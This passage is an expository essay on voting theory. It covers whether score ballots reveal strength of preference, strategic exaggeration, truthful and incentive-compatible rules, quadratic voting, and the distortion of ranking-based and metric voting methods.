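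A ballot could include two imaginary candidates, one diligent and honest, the other lazy and corrupt. Suppose Ann gives them 8 and 2 out of 10, while Ben gives them 6 and 4. If both see the same difference in quality, one of Ben's points is worth three of Ann's, and officials can convert his marks to her scale with the formula

corrected mark = 2 + 3 × (Ben's mark − 4).

Suppose Ann scores the real candidates G and T at 5 and 8, and Ben scores them at 7 and 5. T wins on the raw marks by 13 to 12. Ben's corrected marks are 11 and 5, so with the correction G wins by 16 to 13. But 11 is above the top of the scale, so the correction has removed the equal limits that were supposed to protect voters from one another.

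The correction depends on two assumptions. Ben must rate real candidates in the same way as imaginary ones, and he and Ann must have the same opinion of the imaginary ones. The second assumption is plausible for honesty and diligence, but not for policy, because a description of a tax-cutting candidate will please some voters and annoy others. Asking people to rate the darkness of a grey square avoids that disagreement, but it shows only how they use numbers in general, and someone who never gives a 10 for darkness might still give one to a politician.

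Calibrating ratings with vignettes is better suited to judgements of quality, as in majority judgment, than to utility. Even if a vignette describes the move from destitution to comfort in List's example, it can't show that Ann and Ben would gain equally from it.

Applying such corrections to individual ballots would also be risky. Ben could triple the weight of his vote by pretending to see little difference between the honest candidate and the corrupt one. Officials who rewrote a 7 as an 11 could be accused of tampering, which is Morreau's objection to adjusting grades.

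It would be safer to survey each party's supporters before the election and compare how harshly they grade imaginary candidates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference in how often two groups grade someone below Good, the survey would need up to about 1,600 people in each group. A difference of that size can matter when the result is close, as it was between Royal and Sarkozy at Orsay. If the survey showed such a difference, officials could reword the grades or choose another scale before anyone voted.

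## Whether voters would report strength of preference truthfully

Even if every voter understood the scale in the same way, their scores would reveal strength of preference only if they scored the candidates honestly. The volunteers in the French experiments had little reason to score dishonestly, because their second ballots did not affect who was elected. In a real range-voting election, voters can get a result they prefer by exaggerating their scores.

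### Why a 0.6 becomes a 0 or a 1

Suppose a voter has utilities of 1 for A, 0.6 for C and 0 for B, and may give any score from 0 to 1. Giving A the top score and B the bottom score can only help, so the difficult choice is C's score. If the other voters' totals are 50 for A, 50.5 for C and 20 for B, an honest 0.6 elects C by 51.1 to 51, while a 0 would elect A. If the totals are 30 for A, 50 for C and 50.8 for B, an honest 0.6 elects B by 50.8 to 50.6, while a 1 would elect C.

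Voters don't know these totals in advance, but they often know which candidates are likely to be close. In a large electorate, a ballot's chance of deciding the contest between two candidates is roughly proportional to the difference between their scores on it. Let p be the chance that a full point would decide the contest between A and C, and q the same chance for C and B. If the voter gives C a score of s, the expected gain from these two contests is

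0.4p(1 − s) + 0.6qs = 0.4p + s(0.6q − 0.4p).

The voter gains 0.4 from getting A instead of C, and 0.6 from getting C instead of B. The formula is linear in s, so the best score is 1 if q is more than two thirds of p, and 0 if q is less than that. The table gives the expected gain for two sets of beliefs, in millionths of the gap between A and B.

| Chances per million | C scored 0 | C scored 0.6 | C scored 1 |
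|---|---|---|---|
| p = 3, q = 1 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.6 |
| p = 1, q = 3 | 0.4 | 1.24 | 1.8 |

The honest score is never the best of the three scores. With the second set of beliefs, any voter whose utility for C is above 0.25 should give C a 1, so a 1 could come from a voter who finds C barely tolerable or from one who likes C almost as much as A.

*Preference Intensity Representation* (Núñez and Laslier, 2014) proves that range voting and approval voting are strategically equivalent in large elections. If each voter casts the best ballot given which contests look close, allowing scores between 0 and 1 does not change which candidates can win.

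The result doesn't hold for small electorates, where a middling score can be a voter's best choice. Suppose the voter above sits on a committee with three other members and expects their totals to be either 2 for B, 1.7 for C and 0 for A, or 2 for A, 2.3 for C and 0 for B. Giving C a score of 0.6 elects C in the first case and A in the second. A score of 0 would elect B in the first case, and a score of 1 would elect C in the second.

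Exaggeration does the most damage when only some voters do it. *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) describes an election with 99 voters and a scale from 0 to 100. Ninety-eight voters score A one point above B, and the other gives A 0 and B 100, so B wins by two points. Stretching every ballot to the full range would prevent this result, but voters could still misreport their scores for candidates between their favorite and least favorite. Rescaling every ballot to have equal variance would not reliably stop them either.

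Some people would therefore allow only scores of 0 and 1, so that honest voters don't lose influence to tactical ones. *Generalizations of Divisor Methods to Approval and Score Voting* (2017) accepts that voters have an incentive to use only the ends of the scale but, like Hillinger, defends their freedom to give "suboptimal" scores.

People vote tactically when they can see how. *Strategic, Sincere and Heuristic Voting under Four Election Rules* (Blais, Laslier and colleagues, 2009) reports a laboratory experiment in which a model of rational self-interest predicted individual votes very well under approval voting and in one-round elections, but poorly in two-round elections, where the best vote is harder to work out.

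### Rules that reward honesty

A voting rule is truthful if no voter can do better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the other voters do. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that if at least three candidates can win, and the ballots alone determine the winner, every truthful rule is a dictatorship. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2018), in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, point out that this holds for ballots that score candidates as well as ballots that rank them.

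If chance can help decide the winner, more voting rules give every voter a ballot that is best whatever the others do. Gibbard proved in 1978 that, when the list of possible ballots is finite, any such rule amounts to drawing lots among rules of two simple kinds. One kind uses only one voter's ballot. The other allows only two candidates, fixed in advance, to win.

A rule can also be required to be efficient, meaning that a candidate must not win if every voter prefers another one. A rule that can elect only two candidates fails this requirement when everyone's favourite is a third. A rule that uses only Ann's ballot must elect her favourite when everyone shares it, and because it ignores the other ballots, it must also elect her favourite when nobody else shares it. The only rules left draw a voter at random, perhaps with unequal chances, and elect that voter's favourite. Aanund Hylland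 extended this conclusion in 1980 to ballots on which voters can report any utility.

This rule, known as random dictatorship, ignores strength of preference. If three voters have different favourites but each gives a compromise candidate 0.9, the compromise never wins. The rule's efficiency also depends on each voter having a single favourite. If Ann has A and C as her joint favourites, someone else has to break her tie. Brandl (2015) proved in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* that no way of breaking such ties keeps the rule both truthful and efficient, if an efficient rule must also avoid lotteries that everyone would exchange for a better one.

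Truthful rules can use scores if we give up efficiency. One example is the quadratic lottery of Feige and Tennenholtz, for three candidates. Officials draw one ballot at random. If it gives the middle candidate a score of s, they elect the voter's favourite with probability (4 − s²)/6, the middle candidate with probability (1 + 2s)/6 and the last choice with probability (1 − s)²/6. A voter with a utility of 0.6 for the middle candidate then expects

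[4 − s² + 0.6(1 + 2s)] / 6,

which is highest when s is 0.6. Honesty now pays because raising C's chances takes some probability from A as well as from B. But the voter's last choice still wins about 2.7% of the time, even if everyone else also ranks that candidate last.

Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen calculated how much welfare truthful rules can guarantee when each voter's utilities run from 0 to 1. With three candidates and many voters, random dictatorship guarantees about half the total utility of the best candidate. No truthful rule that uses only rankings can guarantee more than 64.1%, but a mixture of random dictatorship and the quadratic lottery, which uses scores, guarantees more than 66%, so scores help a little. No truthful rule can guarantee 94%, even if it uses scores.

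### A weaker test of honesty

Requiring honesty to be best whatever other people do may be too strict. A voter might be honest because they expect to do best that way, given what they think others will report. A rule is Bayesian incentive compatible if honest reporting maximises each voter's expected utility when everyone else is honest.

In *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility*, Kikuchi and Koriyama (2023) combine this weaker test of honesty with a stronger test of efficiency. A rule passes the efficiency test if, before voters learn their own preferences, no other rule would give someone a higher expected utility without giving anyone a lower one. They prove that only a dictatorship passes both tests. Random dictatorship fails the efficiency test because, in the example with three favourites, everyone would prefer a certain compromise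 worth 0.9 to a one-in-three chance of their favourite.

The theorem holds for any number of voters and candidates from two upwards. It makes these assumptions:

- Each voter's utility for each candidate lies between 0 and 1, and only that voter knows it.
- Every combination of utilities is possible, and the probabilities are spread smoothly over the combinations. Voters' utilities may be correlated.
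- Voters cannot pay one another.

The proof has two steps. First, an efficient rule must choose the candidate with the highest weighted sum of reported utilities. Second, unless one voter has all the weight, some voter has a positive weight of at most half. Suppose that voter's true utilities for two candidates are 0.7 and 0.4. Reporting 1 and 0 instead never hurts the voter and sometimes elects the candidate they prefer, so they have a reason to exaggerate.

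Fixing the ends of everyone's scale at 0 and 1 would prevent that lie, and the theorem's assumptions would no longer hold. But Kikuchi and Koriyama cite an earlier result by Börgers and Postl for such a case, in which two voters rank three options in opposite orders and only their utilities for the middle option are unknown. Even then, only a dictatorship can combine honest reporting with full efficiency.

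These theorems rule out perfect efficiency, but a less efficient rule could still make some use of strength of preference. *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society* (Azrieli, Jain and Kim, 2025) studies this possibility for a group choosing between a reform and the status quo. Members' gains and losses are independent, and some members may typically have more at stake than others. The rule must be anonymous, meaning that swapping two people's reports never changes the result, and it must be Bayesian incentive compatible.

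With two members, no such rule produces a higher expected total utility than the better of two simple ones: passing the reform if either member supports it, or passing it only if both do. In a larger group whose members all have the same probabilities of gaining and losing each amount, some majority threshold is again best. For example, if supporters gain 1 on average and opponents lose 2, the reform should need more than two thirds of the votes.

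In any group of three or more, reported strength of preference can sometimes help. In an example from Azrieli and colleagues, the first two members each stand to gain 10 or lose 100 from a reform, with almost equal chances, and the third almost always stands to gain or lose 1. The best rule based only on the number of supporters requires unanimity. All three support the reform about one time in eight, so the expected total gain is (10 + 10 + 1)/8, or about 2.6.

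A better rule also passes the reform when the reports are 10, 10 and −1. This raises the expected total by 19/8, to 5. The third member might then try to block the reform by claiming a loss of 100. To remove that incentive, the rule also passes the reform when all three report a loss of 100. The lie now stops the reform if the other two would each gain 10, but causes it if they would each lose 100. These cases are equally likely, so lying leaves the chance of reform unchanged. (The rule also passes the reform on reports of 1, 1 and −100, to keep the other members honest.)

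The example shows that majority rule is not always best, but the rule it uses would be hard to apply. The designer must know how likely each member is to have each gain or loss, and must be able to compare the first member's 10 with the third member's 1. Members must also accept a rule that passes a reform even when every member reports that it would be a disaster. The advantage over ordinal rules disappears if truthful reporting must be each member's best choice whatever the others report.

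### Paying for votes

With payments, voters can lose by exaggerating. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, each voter reports an amount and pays for any harm their report does to the others. In the earlier election, voter 1 had 10 units at stake and voters 2 and 3 had 4 each. If each unit represents a willingness to pay £100, A wins by £1,000 to £800. B would have won without voter 1, so voter 1 pays £800. If A were worth only £700 to voter 1, claiming £1,000 would mean paying £800 for a gain of £700. Braverman (2021), in *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money*, describes the mechanism as one in which honesty is best whatever the others do.

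Quadratic voting, a proposal associated with the economist Glen Weyl, uses a simpler price. A voter can buy any number of votes, but v votes cost v² pounds. One vote costs £1, two cost £4 and three cost £9. If each vote raises the chance of winning by p, and winning is worth £W to the voter, the net benefit of buying v votes is

pWv − v².

This is highest when v = pW/2, so people buy votes in proportion to what winning is worth to them. If p is 1/100, voter 1 buys 5 votes for £25, while voters 2 and 3 each buy 2 votes for £4. A wins 5 to 4. If every vote had the same price, anyone who thought a vote worth the price would want as many as they could get, and everyone else would buy none.

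The calculation assumes that voters have the same estimate of p and act independently. If voter 1 persuades four people who don't care about the result to buy one vote each for A, the five votes cost £5 instead of £25.

Even if everyone follows the rules, quadratic voting measures willingness to pay. Suppose voter 1 is rich and gets only a fifth as much utility from a pound as either of the others does. Voter 1 would then gain as much utility from A as £200 would give one of the others, while the others would lose £800 worth between them. Quadratic voting would still elect A. To treat its totals as welfare, we would have to assume that a pound is worth the same to everyone, and Greaves and Lederman rejected that assumption.

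Officials could instead give everyone the same number of credits to spend on several decisions. Suppose each voter has 25 credits for two referendums. Ann has 4 units of utility at stake in the first and 3 in the second, while Ben has 40 and 30. If a vote is equally likely to be decisive in either referendum, both people buy 4 votes in the first and 3 in the second, using up 16 + 9 = 25 credits. Their purchases show which referendum matters more to each of them, but not that Ben has ten times as much at stake as Ann. In a single election between two candidates, everyone would buy 5 votes if the credits had no other use, and the candidate with majority support would win.

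Braverman also replaces money with a fixed budget of tokens, which participants spend over many rounds to give their own preferences more weight. Everyone either gets the result they most want or uses up their budget, so those who use it up have all imposed the same total burden on others, measured in tokens. Honest reporting is approximately the best strategy if the process converges, but Braverman does not prove that it always does.

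### Strategic votes as information

Lehtinen's simulations suggest that misreporting, which counts as a defect in the theorems so far, can help the utilitarian winner when ballots leave little room for detail. *The welfare consequences of strategic behaviour under approval and plurality voting* (Lehtinen 2008) simulates elections with three candidates and 2,001 voters, whose utilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1. Voters get imprecise information about the candidates' support, as they might from a poll, and estimate which ties are likely. They then cast the vote with the highest expected utility. Lehtinen ran 2,000 elections for each set of assumptions and counted how often the utilitarian winner won.

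In some simulations, voters who ranked candidate x second liked x nearly as much as their favourite, while those who ranked y second cared little for y. Under approval voting, about 87% of the voters who ranked x second also voted for x, compared with about 50% for z and 12% for y. If each candidate is the second choice of a third of the electorate, x gains about 580 extra votes, z 330 and y 80. Strength of preference therefore affected the totals, even though voters could not score the candidates.

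The effect was larger under plurality. Ianovski, Teplova and Kuka (2022), in *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules*, report that in Lehtinen's simulations strategic voting raised the share of elections won by the utilitarian winner from about 35% to as much as 95%. The starting share was low partly because Lehtinen made every ranking equally likely, so x had the most first choices only about a third of the time, even when x was nearly always the utilitarian winner. Under approval voting, the share was high whether or not voters were strategic.

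*The Borda rule is also intended for dishonest men* (Lehtinen, 2007) found a similar benefit for the Borda count in simulations with 201 voters. Under the assumptions Lehtinen considered most realistic, 10% to 12% of voters voted strategically, and the utilitarian winner won more often than with honest rankings. The title answers Borda's remark that his method was "intended only for honest men". Strategic voting made the Condorcet winner less likely to win under both the Borda count and approval voting, so someone who shares Felsenthal's view of elections would read the same simulations as evidence of harm.

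Ianovski and colleagues found that strategic voting usually lowered welfare in their simulations, most of which had ten voters. But only one voter was strategic, and that voter knew how everyone else would vote. In Lehtinen's model, strategic votes for a widely liked candidate outnumber those against, which cannot happen when only one person votes strategically. Ianovski and colleagues also measured welfare by candidates' places in the rankings, which did not account for strength of preference. They cite a study of open primaries by Chen and Yang in which welfare was lowest when only one party's supporters were strategic and highest when everyone was.

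In Lehtinen's model, range voting would always elect the utilitarian winner if voters reported their utilities exactly, so exaggeration could only make the outcome worse. The high figures for approval voting are more reassuring, because they suggest that range voting would do only slightly worse if everyone used only 0s and 1s, though they come from invented electorates with three candidates.

Strategic votes also don't show how much one voter has at stake compared with another. Lehtinen varied the size of different groups' utilities and found that strategic voting remained beneficial. But in his models of approval and plurality voting, doubling all of a voter's utilities wouldn't change that voter's choice, because it would double the expected gain from every vote. The people in the valley therefore can't use strategic voting to show how much the dam would harm them. With only two candidates,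 their best vote is for A, and B still wins.

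## What is lost when voters only rank

A ranking can't show that one voter would lose a home while another would barely notice the result. Since 2006, computer scientists have studied how much welfare an election can lose because of this. They suppose that every voter has a utility for each candidate and that adding these utilities across voters makes sense, but that officials see only the rankings. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced a measure of the loss, which they named distortion. Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, define it as the largest possible value of

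(highest total utility of any candidate) / (total utility of the winner).

A voting method with a distortion of 3 always elects a candidate with at least a third of the highest total utility. Unlike Pivato's results on large electorates, distortion reflects only the worst case, however unlikely. Most research on distortion assumes that each voter's utilities are zero or more and sum to 1.

### A hundred voters and two candidates

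Suppose 51 of 100 voters slightly prefer A to B, with a utility of about 0.5 for each candidate, and the other 49 have a utility of 1 for B and 0 for A. Majority rule elects A, although A's total utility is about 25.5 and B's is about 74.5. If the 51 instead had a utility of 1 for A and 0 for B, A would have the higher total, 51 to 49. The rankings are the same in both cases, so officials can't tell from them which candidate has the higher total.

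If a share s of the voters prefers the winner, the worst case always has this form, and the ratio is

(1 − s/2) / (s/2) = (2 − s)/s.

If each voter's utilities sum to 1, the loser's total utility can be at most 3 times the winner's when voters split evenly, about 2.3 times when the winner has 60% support and about 1.2 times at 90%. In the dam election, where 60% preferred B, A's total could therefore be at most about 2.3 times B's. The limit is higher when the minority's candidate wins, and would be 3.1 if officials chose B in the 100-voter election.

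A coin toss gives a better guarantee than either choice. The two totals always add up to 100, so the toss produces 50 on average, and neither candidate's total can exceed 75.5. The distortion is therefore 75.5/50, or 1.51, but the candidate most voters opposed has a one-in-two chance of winning.

### Why the loss grows with the number of candidates

With n voters and m candidates, the plurality winner is the first choice of at least n/m voters. Each of them values the winner at 1/m or more, because each voter's utilities sum to 1 and a favourite is worth at least the average. The winner's total is therefore at least n/m². No candidate's total can exceed n, so the distortion of plurality is at most m².

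A ranking method that always names a single winner can't do much better. Suppose 800 voters rank ten candidates, eight of whom are each the first choice of a different group of 100 voters. Four of these groups rank Y second, and the other four rank Z second. If the method elects Y or Z, the winner's total utility could be 0, because voters might care only about their first choices.

Suppose instead that the method elects W, one of the eight, and that W's supporters rank Z second. They may be indifferent among all ten candidates, which gives W a total of 100 × 1/10 = 10 if all other voters value W at 0. The 400 voters who rank Y second may value Y as much as their favourite, at 1/2 each. Adding 10 from W's supporters gives Y a total of 210, which is 21 times W's. If W's supporters had ranked Y second, the same argument would apply to Z. A similar election with 20 candidates gives a ratio of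 91. Doubling the number of candidates roughly quadruples the loss, so it is of order m².

Plurality is thus about as good as any such method by this measure, and some methods that use the whole ranking are much worse. Suppose 33 voters rank the candidates A, C, B, D, another 33 rank them B, C, D, A, and another 33 rank them D, C, A, B. C beats every other candidate by 66 to 33 and wins the Borda count with 198 points to each rival's 132. But if voters care only about their favourites, C's total utility is 0. The Borda count and pairwise majority therefore have unlimited distortion.

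Most people would still call C a good compromise. If all 99 voters valued both C and their favourite at 1/2, C's total would be three times any other candidate's, but plurality would not elect C. Plurality has the better guarantee only because a favourite must be worth at least 1/m, while a second choice may be worth nothing. Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Computational Aspects of Distortion* that there is always a worst case in which each voter values their top few candidates equally and the rest at 0.

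### Drawing lots

Lotteries reduce the distortion from order m² to order √m, and Craig Boutilier and colleagues proved that lotteries can't reduce it further. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2022) presents the first method to reach that limit.

With 100 candidates, officials would draw a committee of ten at random. They would set the odds of drawing each possible committee so that, for any candidate x, on average at most a tenth of voters prefer x to everyone on the committee. Such odds always exist. The officials would then toss a coin to elect either a random member of the committee or a random candidate from all 100.

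Let x be the best candidate. For voters who like at least one committee member as much as x, x is worth at most ten times as much as a random member. The remaining voters number at most n/10 on average, and each gets at most 1 from x. A random draw from all 100 candidates gives each voter an expected 1/100, or n/100 in total, which is a tenth of n/10. So x's total is at most ten times the expected totals of the two draws combined, and at most 20 times the expected total of the whole procedure. Without lotteries, the construction with Y and Z gives a ratio of about 2,450 for 100 candidates.

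A simpler lottery by Boutilier and colleagues picks a candidate uniformly at random half of the time. Otherwise, it picks each candidate with probability proportional to their score, which is the sum of 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second place, 1/3 for each third place and so on. Its distortion is slightly higher, of order √(m log m), and no voter can gain by misreporting their ranking.

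Officials can calculate the best lottery for the rankings they receive, and it may include only the leading candidates. This matters because few electorates would accept a president drawn at random from every name on the ballot. In an example from Ebadian and colleagues, three voters rank the candidates A, B, C; B, A, C; and A, C, B. If A wins outright, B's total utility could be 2.5 times A's. Giving A a 59% chance and B a 41% chance lowers the worst ratio to about 1.5. The later work on computing distortion also found that, with few candidates, exact distortions are much lower than the general formulas suggest, and a different method can have the lowest distortion.

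### Voters and candidates as points

A second model represents voters and candidates as points in a space, such as a map or a set of political positions. The distance between a voter and a candidate measures how poorly the candidate suits the voter, so voters rank nearer candidates higher. Distortion is now the total distance from voters to the winner divided by the lowest such total for any candidate.

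Suppose A and B are two miles apart. If 51 voters stand halfway between them, slightly closer to A, and 49 stand where B does, A wins by majority rule. The voters' distances to A add up to 51 × 1 + 49 × 2 = 149 miles, while their distances to B add up to 51. The ratio is again 2.9, and with an even split it would be 3.

The loss no longer has to grow with the number of candidates. Let D be the distance between A and B, and suppose that at least half of the n voters prefer A. Each of these voters is at least D/2 from B, since otherwise they would be closer to B than to A. The total distance from all voters to B is therefore at least nD/4. A's supporters are no farther from A than from B, and each of the other voters is at most D farther, because they could reach A by going through B. There are at most n/2 of these other voters, so electing A instead of B adds at most nD/2 to the total distance,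 which is at most twice the total for B. A candidate who beats or ties every other by majority therefore has a distortion of at most 3.

Condorcet's cycles make the general case harder. In 2020, Vasilis Gkatzelis, Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah proved that some candidate always has a distortion of at most 3, even in a cycle. Plurality veto, a later method, is a simple way to find such a candidate. Each candidate starts with a point for every first-choice vote. Voters then take turns removing a point from their least favourite of the candidates who still have any, and the last candidate with a point wins.

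For lotteries, the lowest possible distortion lies between 2.1126 and 2.1248. Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) proved the upper limit in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, using a generalisation of the maximal lotteries that Brandl and Brandt studied. Until 2023, nobody had found a lottery with a distortion below 3 for elections of every size. Seddighin (2026) achieves this in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* with a lottery between only two candidates, which voters might find easier to accept than one that could elect almost anybody.

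Part of this performance depends on having voters' full rankings. In *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules*, Lin and Wang (2026) study methods that use only the share of voters who prefer one candidate to the other in each pair.

| What the method learns | Lowest distortion with a single winner | Lowest distortion with a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Every voter's ranking | 3 | Between 2.1126 and 2.1248 |
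| The share of voters on each side of every pair | Between 3.1828 and 3.8284 | 3 |

### What a few numerical questions add

Officials could also ask voters for a few numbers, such as how much their favourite candidate is worth to them. Suppose they do this in the 100-voter election and add each answer to that candidate's total. A gets 51 × 0.5 = 25.5 and B gets 49 × 1 = 49, so B wins.

Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2019), in *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain*, show that asking each voter how much their favourite is worth to them lowers the distortion from order m² to order m, where m is the number of candidates. This is because the best candidate's total can't exceed the sum of what voters' favourites are worth to them, and the winner's total is at least 1/m of that sum. If utilities can be any non-negative numbers, no method that asks each voter a single question can do better than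 order m.

Officials who can ask a voter more questions can search the voter's ranking. With 1,000 candidates, they need about ten questions to find the lowest-ranked candidate worth at least a given fraction of the favourite, because each answer halves the remaining list. They then treat everyone between the favourite and that candidate as worth only as much as that candidate. With m candidates, a single search with the fraction set at 1/√m lowers the distortion to order √m. If officials repeat the search for 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, down to about 1/m, they can value every candidate who matters to within a factor of 2, so the distortion no longer grows with m.

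| Questions per voter, besides the ranking | Distortion without lotteries |
|---|---|
| None | Order m² |
| One | Order m |
| About log m | Order √m |
| About log² m | A constant |

The searches in the last row are useful only for long lists. With 16 candidates, log² m is 16 (using base-2 logarithms), so officials could just as well ask about every candidate. With 1,000 projects competing for a city's budget, the searches take about 100 questions instead of 1,000, which is still more than most residents would answer. If answers are imprecise but all within a fixed factor of the truth, the constants in Amanatidis and colleagues' guarantees get worse, but the orders in the table stay the same.

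Voters can give less precise information by using threshold approvals. In *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting* (Latifian, Nilipour and Voudouris, 2026), voters report only which candidates are worth at least certain fixed amounts to them. With eight candidates and utilities that sum to 1 for each voter, the amounts might be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. For each voter, officials value a candidate at the highest amount the candidate reaches, or at 0 if the candidate is below 1/16. They then add these values across voters and elect the candidate with the highest total.

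This estimate understates any value above 1/16 by at most half. Ignoring smaller values removes at most 1/16 per voter, and the best candidate is worth at least 1/8 per voter on average, so at least half of that candidate's total remains. The winner therefore has at least a quarter of the best total. In general, t thresholds give a distortion of at most 2(2m)^(1/t). For eight candidates, this is 32 with one threshold, 8 with two and 4 with four. About log m thresholds are enough to keep the distortion below a constant as m grows, and a lottery needs only one threshold to achieve distortion of order √m.

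A ballot with four thresholds sorts candidates into five groups, much like the verbal grades in majority judgment. But each group is defined numerically, and a voter is unlikely to know whether a candidate provides an eighth of the combined utility of all eight candidates.

### Marking strong preferences

Voters might find it easier to mark large gaps in their rankings. *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues, 2026) studies such ballots in the model with distances. A voter marks the gap between two consecutive candidates in their ranking if the first is, say, at most half as far away as the second. In the example with A and B two miles apart, the 49 voters at B's position would mark their preference and the 51 in the middle would not, so officials would have grounds to elect B.

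With this definition of a large gap, no method that names a single winner can guarantee a distortion below 2 for two candidates, or below about 2.9 for ten. Marks help less in a long ranking because many unmarked gaps can combine into a large difference in distance. If each candidate is almost twice as far away as the one before, a voter marks no gaps, even though the tenth candidate is hundreds of times as far away as the first. Abbaszadeh and colleagues' method achieves a distortion well below 3 when voters place their first mark near the top.

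These improvements require voters to mark every gap that qualifies. If marking is optional, the guarantee returns to 3, since voters might mark nothing. Voters who want more influence could also mark gaps that don't qualify, much as they would exaggerate scores.

### When rankings contain mistakes

The analysis so far assumes that a voter who prefers A by a hair always ranks A first. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, assume instead that voters make mistakes, and make more of them when candidates are close. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a voter ranks A above B with probability

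1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(A) − u(B)))),

where a higher β means fewer mistakes. Return to the 100 voters, and let β be 4. The 51 who are almost indifferent now split about evenly, while those who care only about B rank B first 98% of the time. B can expect about 74 votes. Strength of preference affects the result because people with weak preferences largely cancel one another out.

This changes which methods do best. In a large electorate, the distortion of the Borda count is at most

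β(1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

however many candidates there are. The same limit applies to Copeland's method, which elects whoever wins the most pairwise contests. When β is 4, the limit is about 4.1. With 100 candidates, plurality's distortion is at least 26, because similar candidates can still split the vote. The distortion of plurality veto, which is optimal in the model with distances, now grows slowly with the number of candidates. *Distortion of AI Alignment* had already established how much room for improvement remains. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that, with many candidates, no method can get below half of the Borda limit unless it gives a Condorcet loser more than a 1/m chance of winning.

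Alipour and Goyal conclude that distortion agrees with ordinary judgements about voting methods once voters can make mistakes. Allowing for mistakes removes the odd result that plurality beats the Borda count, but the mistakes have to be independent. If the 51 nearly indifferent voters all follow the order of names on the ballot, as some voters in Ohio seem to have done, they could all rank A first and elect A.

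The formula also gives every voter the same β, which assumes that people are equally good at telling options apart. This assumption provides a common unit, as it does with Edgeworth's smallest noticeable pleasure. But a careful voter with a mild preference may make mistakes as often as a careless voter with a strong one, and the model would then assign their preferences the same strength.

### Whether the framework assumes the comparison in dispute

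A sceptic can make a similar objection to every result in this literature. In the 100-voter election, B has the higher total only because a B supporter's gain from 0 to 1 is counted as larger than an A supporter's gain of 0.5. As in the earlier three-voter election, no lottery between A and B could show that it is larger. If officials instead score every voter's favourite at 1 and the other candidate at 0, as relative utilitarianism does, A wins by 51 to 49, and majority rule elects the candidate with the higher total.

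The model with distances also uses a common unit for all voters. Suppose the 49 voters at B's position cared 1,000 times as much, so that each was 2,000 miles from A. Then A and B would be 2,000 miles apart, and nobody could stand one mile from both. In this model, no voter's stake in the choice between A and B can exceed the sum of another voter's distances to the two candidates. The value questions also require a common unit, because officials add one voter's answer to another's, even though Amanatidis and colleagues' results for these questions don't require each voter's utilities to sum to 1.

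In *Preferences & Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, slides for a Harvard class, Kopec and Wang present this as a dispute between computer scientists and economists. They quote a survey by Anshelevich and colleagues, which says the existence of cardinal utility is "rarely disputed", and insert "interpersonally comparable" in brackets. The original sentence concerns only cardinal utility, but the insertion is fair because the survey goes on to add utilities across people.

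Kopec and Wang had students assign utilities summing to 1 to four snacks. Each group then tried to agree on extended preferences like Harsanyi's, such as whether it is better to be one member with their favourite snack or another member with theirs. Kopec and Wang see no problem with comparing utilities if everyone agrees on such preferences, including those over lotteries. Four students discussing snacks might reach that agreement, but an electorate could not.

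Defenders of the sum-to-1 rule can reply that it describes a goal instead of a fact about voters. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) points out that assuming the rule is equivalent to letting utilities take any size, then scaling each voter's utilities to sum to 1 before adding them up. The rule then becomes a way to give voters equal weight, and distortion measures how far a method falls short of that ideal. This answers the objection that the rule hides a factual assumption, but there is more than one way to define equal weight. A voter who likes five of ten candidates equally and gets no utility from the others gives each of the five 0.2 if utilities must sum to 1, but 1 if the favourite's utility is set to 1 instead. Some results hold under both rules, such as the order √m distortion of Ebadian and colleagues' committee lottery.

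Cai and colleagues defend the other model by arguing that nobody has to believe in a particular map of voters and candidates, because the guarantee holds for every map that fits the rankings. That is a good answer to doubts about the shape of the map, but it doesn't address doubts about whether different voters' dissatisfaction can be compared, since every such map measures it in the same unit for all voters.

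The results can still be useful to someone who, like Sen, accepts only rough comparisons between voters' utilities. Suppose each voter's true utilities are between one and k times the normalised ones. The best candidate's total is then at most k times as high, and the winner's is no lower, so the distortion is at most k times as high. If the B supporters in the 100-voter election have twice as much at stake as the A supporters, the ratio rises from 2.9 to about 4.8, within the limit of 2 × 2.9 = 5.8.

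On Arrow's 1951 view, or Felsenthal's, distortion is a ratio of two meaningless totals, so a low figure is no reason to prefer a method. Yet one theorem about distortion supports their view of what rankings contain. *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules* (2016) reports that, with no assumptions about utilities, every method that names a single winner has unlimited distortion, and every lottery has distortion of at least order m, where m is the number of candidates. Picking a candidate uniformly at random already achieves m, because the best candidate has a 1/m chance of winning. Without some assumption that links voters' scales, counting the rankings therefore gives no better guarantee of total welfare than ignoring them.

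One kind of guarantee doesn't need a common unit. Ebadian and colleagues also measure outcomes by the nth root of the product of voters' utilities. As with the product rule that Baccelli discusses, comparisons on this measure don't depend on each person's unit, but they do need a natural zero. If half the voters care only about A and half only about B, for example, the measure is highest when each candidate has an even chance of winning, because electing either for certain would leave half the voters with 0 and make the product 0. A lottery based only on rankings can always come within a factor of order log m of the best possible result on this measure.

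The measure is therefore better suited to a budget that officials can divide between projects than to an office that only one candidate can hold.
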